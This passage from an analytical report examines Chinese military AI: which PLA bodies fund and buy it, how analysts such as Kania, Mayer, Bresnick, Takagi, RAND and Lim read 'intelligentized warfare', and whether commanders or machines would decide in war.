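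The services and the arms companies also run AI efforts. The air force holds a contest for swarms of intelligent drones, and seven state arms conglomerates opened AI institutes in 2021 and 2022, according to Wang Hsiu-wen. Her survey of private suppliers includes Yuanting Technology, a Xiamen company that sells AI models and decision software to the military. Its client list includes the Commission, the Equipment Development Department, the army, navy and air force, the Academy of Military Science, the National University of Defense Technology and several arms conglomerates. Such a list is partly advertising and gives no amounts, but it shows how many customers besides the Commission a military AI company can have. The Academy of Military Science has a further claim to influence because the government chose it to lead military research.

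The government does not publish the budgets that could show which of these bodies matters most. Cheung notes that the official defense budget has only three categories (personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment) and leaves out most research and development. That money passes through SASTIND, special programs and subsidies to arms companies. He cites an estimate by the scholars Sun Yutao and Cong Cao, who examined the 2011 accounts of 71 central agencies and found that they made up 44 percent of the central government's spending on science and technology. Eight security-related bodies, including the defense ministry and SASTIND, had disclosed nothing. If those eight spent the rest, their total was about 110 billion yuan, equal to 18 percent of that year's defense budget. The estimate does not separate the PLA's share from SASTIND's, and it covers a year before the Commission existed.

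### What CSET's procurement study can show

Purchasing records are more open than budgets. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used further models to extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, a broad definition that covers translation software, drones and logistics systems.

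In all, 3,789 organizations appeared as bidders and 1,560 won something. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. For a closer look, McFaul and colleagues took the 338 organizations with at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' wins to their parent companies:

- State-owned companies won the most money, $242.9 million, with an average contract of about $747,000. CETC led with 90 contracts.
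- Companies that do not report state ownership made up 243 of the 338 and won the most contracts, 764, but these averaged only about $170,000.
- Universities and research institutes won 423 contracts, which averaged about $161,000. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 of them.

The PLA published 1,039 such notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent, which does not match its counts). The collection lacks most notices from January to April 2023. It also contains no classified contracts, so McFaul and colleagues do not treat it as representative of everything the PLA buys.

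The study reveals little about the Commission because it sorts contracts by seller, not by which part of the PLA bought the technology. It also covers purchases, and research grants from the 173 Plan may never appear in procurement notices. The Commission has a duty to promote military-civil fusion, but McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy had caused the large number of private suppliers, so that number can't be confidently credited to the Commission.

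Wang Hsiu-wen praises the study but notes that it doesn't explain how private companies get the contracts. Part of her answer is that they meet military buyers through learned societies. Her main example is the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, which has more than 13,000 individual members and holds a yearly conference alongside a military technology fair in Beijing. An air force research unit chairs its council, which includes private companies, military laboratories and arms conglomerates. Companies can learn there what the PLA wants before a tender appears. If she is right, companies learn some of the military's priorities without the Commission's involvement.

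### The records that would settle the question

The most useful record would be the Commission's annual spending by program and field, alongside the same figures for the Equipment Development Department, the services and SASTIND. These figures would show what share of the Commission's money goes to military AI, and what share of the PLA's money for AI research comes from the Commission. The Commission could spend half its budget on AI and still provide only a small part of the PLA's AI research funding.

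Judging the Commission's influence over plans would require different evidence, such as successive drafts of the PLA's five-year plan with a note of who proposed each change. These would show how often the Commission's ideas survived objections from the department and the services. The drafts are secret, and historians may have to wait decades for them.

Researchers could make progress sooner by following individual projects. Chinese journal articles often name their funder and project number, as the paper on DARPA does. They could collect all the articles that credit the Commission, sort them by subject, and look for the same teams and technologies in later contracts from the Equipment Development Department. A high rate of follow-on contracts would suggest that the Commission picks the ideas that the PLA later buys. Secret projects produce few articles, so the method would work best for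 basic research and worst for weapons.

CSET's collection could also help if enough of the notices identify the purchasing unit to sort them by buyer. McFaul and colleagues were also planning a report on the PLA's requests for bids, which describe the technology in more detail than the award notices. Comparing the dates of those requests with the dates of the Commission's earlier calls would show whether the Commission tends to take an interest in a technology before the requests for bids appear.

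## How Kania and other analysts read the concept, and where they disagree

Elsa Kania testified on intelligentization to a US congressional commission in February 2017, when she was an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group. By November she was writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's short biography, *Elsa Kania* (2023), lists her book *Fighting to Innovate* as due that year. Other analysts have since studied larger samples of Chinese texts. They disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is doctrine yet, whether the PLA believes it can fight that way, and whether commanders or machines would make the decisions.

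### Kania's method and how her reading changed

Kania works from open sources: Chinese newspapers, government plans, technical papers, patents and the PLA's purchasing notices. In her 2017 testimony, she warned that nobody can be sure how much of this material is true or what it leaves out. Most of that testimony lists the drones each PLA service flew, and she discusses AI toward the end.

Wang Changqing, an engineer at the state missile maker CASIC, told reporters that future Chinese cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI. Kania could not verify this but thought some early progress plausible because CASIC had been interested in "missile intelligentization" since the early 2000s. She gave more credit to press reports that the team of Liu Zhong, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, had delivered a new command system to PLA units by December 2015. She concluded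 that the PLA might already have made significant progress in bringing AI into command, although she had no details of what the system could do.

Nine months later, in *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania turned from equipment to strategy. She argued that the PLA was moving beyond weapons aimed at particular American weaknesses and had begun competing to innovate, and she urged the US military to recognize it as a true peer competitor. She added in a footnote that referring to "the PLA" did not mean its leaders held a single view. The PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy, and she thought its technical officers and its commanders probably had different views.

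That caution became more prominent in her later work. When Kania testified again in June 2019, she judged that it was too early to speak of formal doctrine. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), she wrote about weapons "described or advertised" as autonomous or intelligentized, which separates a manufacturer's label from what the weapon can do. In a 2021 academic article, she said that intelligentization is hard to define precisely and that PLA writers use the word inconsistently. She added that her own understanding of it had evolved since 2017, but she still held that China's military leaders expect the form of war to change.

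Some of this difficulty comes from the subject. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024) points out that military AI is mostly intangible and changes quickly, and that China keeps its uses of it secret. Satellite photographs can show a new missile but not the software inside a command post.

### Doctrine or aspiration

Doctrine is the authorized guidance that officers follow when they plan and fight. The PLA's nearest equivalent is its operational regulations, which are binding and mostly secret. Scholars write textbooks such as *Science of Military Strategy* to teach officers how to think about war, and no unit has to follow these books. Scholars might explain in a textbook that swarms of drones could overwhelm a fleet's defenses, but a regulation would have to specify which commander may release the swarm and what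 the drones do if they lose contact with him.

Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that intelligentized warfare is already PLA doctrine, no longer just an aspiration. He cites the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University. In his reading, the book makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and treats AI, autonomy, big data and operations against the enemy's thinking as essential to Chinese strategy. The book matters because the university trains senior officers, who will take what they learn there into their commands.

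Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, treats the textbook as doctrine without discussing the difference. His short article cites the book as a whole and does not quote its passages on AI, so readers cannot check how firm the textbook's claims are. The university's 2017 edition already had a section on military competition in AI, which makes the "decisive doctrinal turn" he describes look more gradual. Elsewhere he calls the book a "doctrinal bet" that China can close the gap through risky innovation, which is closer to an aspiration than to doctrine.

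Kania made this judgment in 2019, so the 2020 edition of the textbook could have made it outdated. But Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reported that the PLA had still not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and he considered its definitions purposefully vague. The PLA can write precise definitions when it wants to, as in its official 2011 dictionary, which Kania quotes and which defines an intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. In 2022, two years after the textbook appeared, Xi was still telling the PLA to study this kind of warfare, which is also consistent with an unfinished concept.

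The text of the regulations would settle the question. In November 2020 the CMC issued a trial outline for joint operations, the top document in a new set of regulations, but it has not published the contents. If the outline or the rules beneath it include instructions for commanders on using AI, Mayer is right about the PLA, although his textbook does not prove it. Training standards would be the next best evidence. According to Kania, the PLA drafted its first outline for training and evaluating drone units in 2001. A similar document for testing officers on commanding with AI would show that the idea had become required practice. Until one appears, Kania's caution fits the public evidence better, though Mayer's article does show that the PLA teaches the idea to its officers.

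### Whether the PLA believes it can do it

Even a published regulation would not show that the PLA could carry it out. Analysts at CSET similarly called high-level plans poor indicators of AI development in practice, and critics can dismiss such plans as "cheap talk". The analysts recommended also reading what officers and defense engineers write. Liu Guozhi had presented AI as a chance to overtake the United States, but people who write for Chinese specialists have less reason to impress foreigners.

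Three later studies take up this approach: Bresnick's; Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), from the US National Defense University Press; and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues.

| Study | Texts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 Chinese journal articles, 59 of which discuss obstacles | 2020 to 2022 |
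| Takagi | About 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory, 132 of which mention intelligentization | 2023 |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals, plus news reports and officers' statements | January 2024 to July 2025 |

A shortage of data is the complaint that recurs most clearly across all three studies. Bresnick found researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy who said the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Other writers noted that China has not fought a war in more than four decades and that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in a real battle. The *PLA Daily* writers in Takagi's sample added that reconnaissance and intercepted communications arrive without labels identifying their contents for the software, and that a deceptive enemy mixes false signals with true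 ones. In the RAND sample, researchers were still short of data on underwater operations and complex air combat. They proposed generating artificial data and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples.

The writers Bresnick studied also worried about weak sensors, unreliable communications, a lack of common standards and inadequate testing. They doubted that soldiers would trust software whose reasoning nobody can explain. Most of them believed the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy". Bresnick thinks this may overstate the problem.

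The RAND paper covers the people who would use the technology in more detail. Some PLA writers want standard AI courses for officers, because a commander has to ask the software sensible questions and recognize its limits. They warn of "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing a commander what fits its patterns and he overlooks everything else. Wang and colleagues connect these concerns to an older PLA complaint, the "five incapables", about officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. AI might help such officers, but they would also have trouble noticing when it was wrong.

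Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, asked why the PLA continues if it knows all this. He answers that PLA writers expect AI to create new forms of war in which some of today's problems will no longer matter. He compares these problems to the horse manure that piled up in London's streets early in the twentieth century, which disappeared when cars replaced horses. As a caution against this hope, he cites the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who predicted that bombing alone would break an enemy's will. He notes that no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Takagi wrongly states that Xi did not mention intelligentization at the 2017 congress, but the error does not affect his survey.

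The PLA's own publications contain both optimism and doubt. Liu Zhen of the South China Morning Post, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, describes a *PLA Daily* commentary that urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, arguing that the US-Israeli campaign against Iran had brought AI-driven warfare to a "turning point". Writers who list obstacles usually want faster integration too, and an engineer who complains about scarce data may be arguing for funding.

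The choice of sources also affects the findings. Bresnick focused on the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so his sample cannot show how common pessimism is. He also counted a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence of a weakness, reasoning that writers risk their careers if they criticize the PLA openly. This is sensible, but it could lead him to count routine calls for research as admissions of weakness. Many of the writers he studied were outside the PLA, and he makes no claim about their influence. Wang and colleagues go further, writing that many PLA "decisionmakers" are starting to recognize the challenges, but much of their evidence comes from academics, and one of the people they quote is a cadet.

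The studies seem to contradict each other on escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that military AI could make wars start or escalate more easily, and Takagi found the same fear in the *PLA Daily*. Wang and colleagues found little PLA research on escalation and list it among the PLA's potential blind spots. The difference probably comes from what they read. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which favor articles about escalation, while the RAND team read mainly technical journals on subjects such as missiles, control systems and electronic warfare, where engineers have little reason to discuss how a crisis might spread.

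Silence in open sources is hard to interpret because an analyst can take it as a sign of either neglect or progress. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PLA researchers may lack interest in escalation, may discuss it in classified journals, or may leave it to civilians. In 2017 Kania noticed that Chinese researchers were publishing less about using drones to guide missiles over the horizon, and suggested that the work might have moved from concept to hardware.

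This ambiguity affects the most important finding in the RAND paper. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up the decision cycle or coordinate groups of machines. Yet Liu Zhong's team had reportedly delivered its command system almost a decade before the period the paper covers. The system may have contained little AI, it may have fallen short of expectations, or the PLA may have stopped writing about it. Results from exercises that pitted units with AI-assisted command against units without it, under jamming and deception, would show which explanation is right and whether the PLA's confidence is based on experience.

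### Commander or machine

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania wrote that the PLA could prove less averse than the US military to taking people out of the loop if doing so brought an advantage, though she expected it to worry about controlling the machines. In her February testimony, she suggested that the PLA might also move faster toward autonomy because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. Some of the writers Bresnick later studied recommended greater autonomy as a way around poor communications.

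The PLA's official line is that the human commander has final authority over operations using AI. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim 2026) reports a search of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026, which found 45 articles that explicitly stated this position in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Writers in the newspaper justify it on professional grounds, arguing that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

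Over the same period, the number of articles about AI rose 160 percent, from 967 to 2,513. Affirmations of the commander's authority therefore rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 per hundred articles on AI. At the earlier rate, the newspaper would have printed about 117 affirmations in 2025, so growth in AI coverage accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase in affirmations. Articles linking AI to command are a closer comparison. They roughly tripled, and relative to them the affirmations became only slightly more frequent. Lim's figures show that the newspaper kept affirming the commander's authority as enthusiasm for AI grew, but they are weaker evidence that it emphasizes that authority more than before.

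Lim acknowledges that he matched keywords and nearby phrases instead of classifying each article by hand, so his numbers measure how often writers use certain language. A writer might also use "human-in-the-loop", one of his phrases, to describe a stage that the PLA should eventually leave behind. He treats the articles as evidence of the institution's commitment, not of what officers privately believe.

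Lim's larger argument is that the PLA was insisting nothing could replace experienced commanders while it was running out of them. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the CMC in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained. He had made his career in the PLA's discipline inspection system and had never commanded troops in the field. Liu's post was still vacant when Lim wrote in August.

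In Lim's view, Xi does not fully trust his army's competence, so he removes commanders he distrusts and hopes AI will make up for the loss. Mayer's reading of the 2020 textbook gives this some support, since Mayer thinks the PLA wants AI to speed up centralized decisions and may use it to let senior leaders watch operations in detail. But Lim's evidence for Xi's motive is mostly timing. Xi ordered faster intelligentization in 2017, five years before he appointed the men he later removed, and he could have purged them over corruption or loyalty, without considering AI. He also chairs the body that publishes the *PLA Daily*, so the newspaper's promise that commanders will decide carries his authority too.

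A commander could keep final authority either in the loop, approving each action, or only on it, supervising and able to intervene. To find out which the PLA intends, analysts would need records from exercises showing how long officers have to review the software's proposals and how often they reject them. They would also need to know whether engineers program an armed drone to return to base, wait, or continue the attack if it loses contact with its operator.
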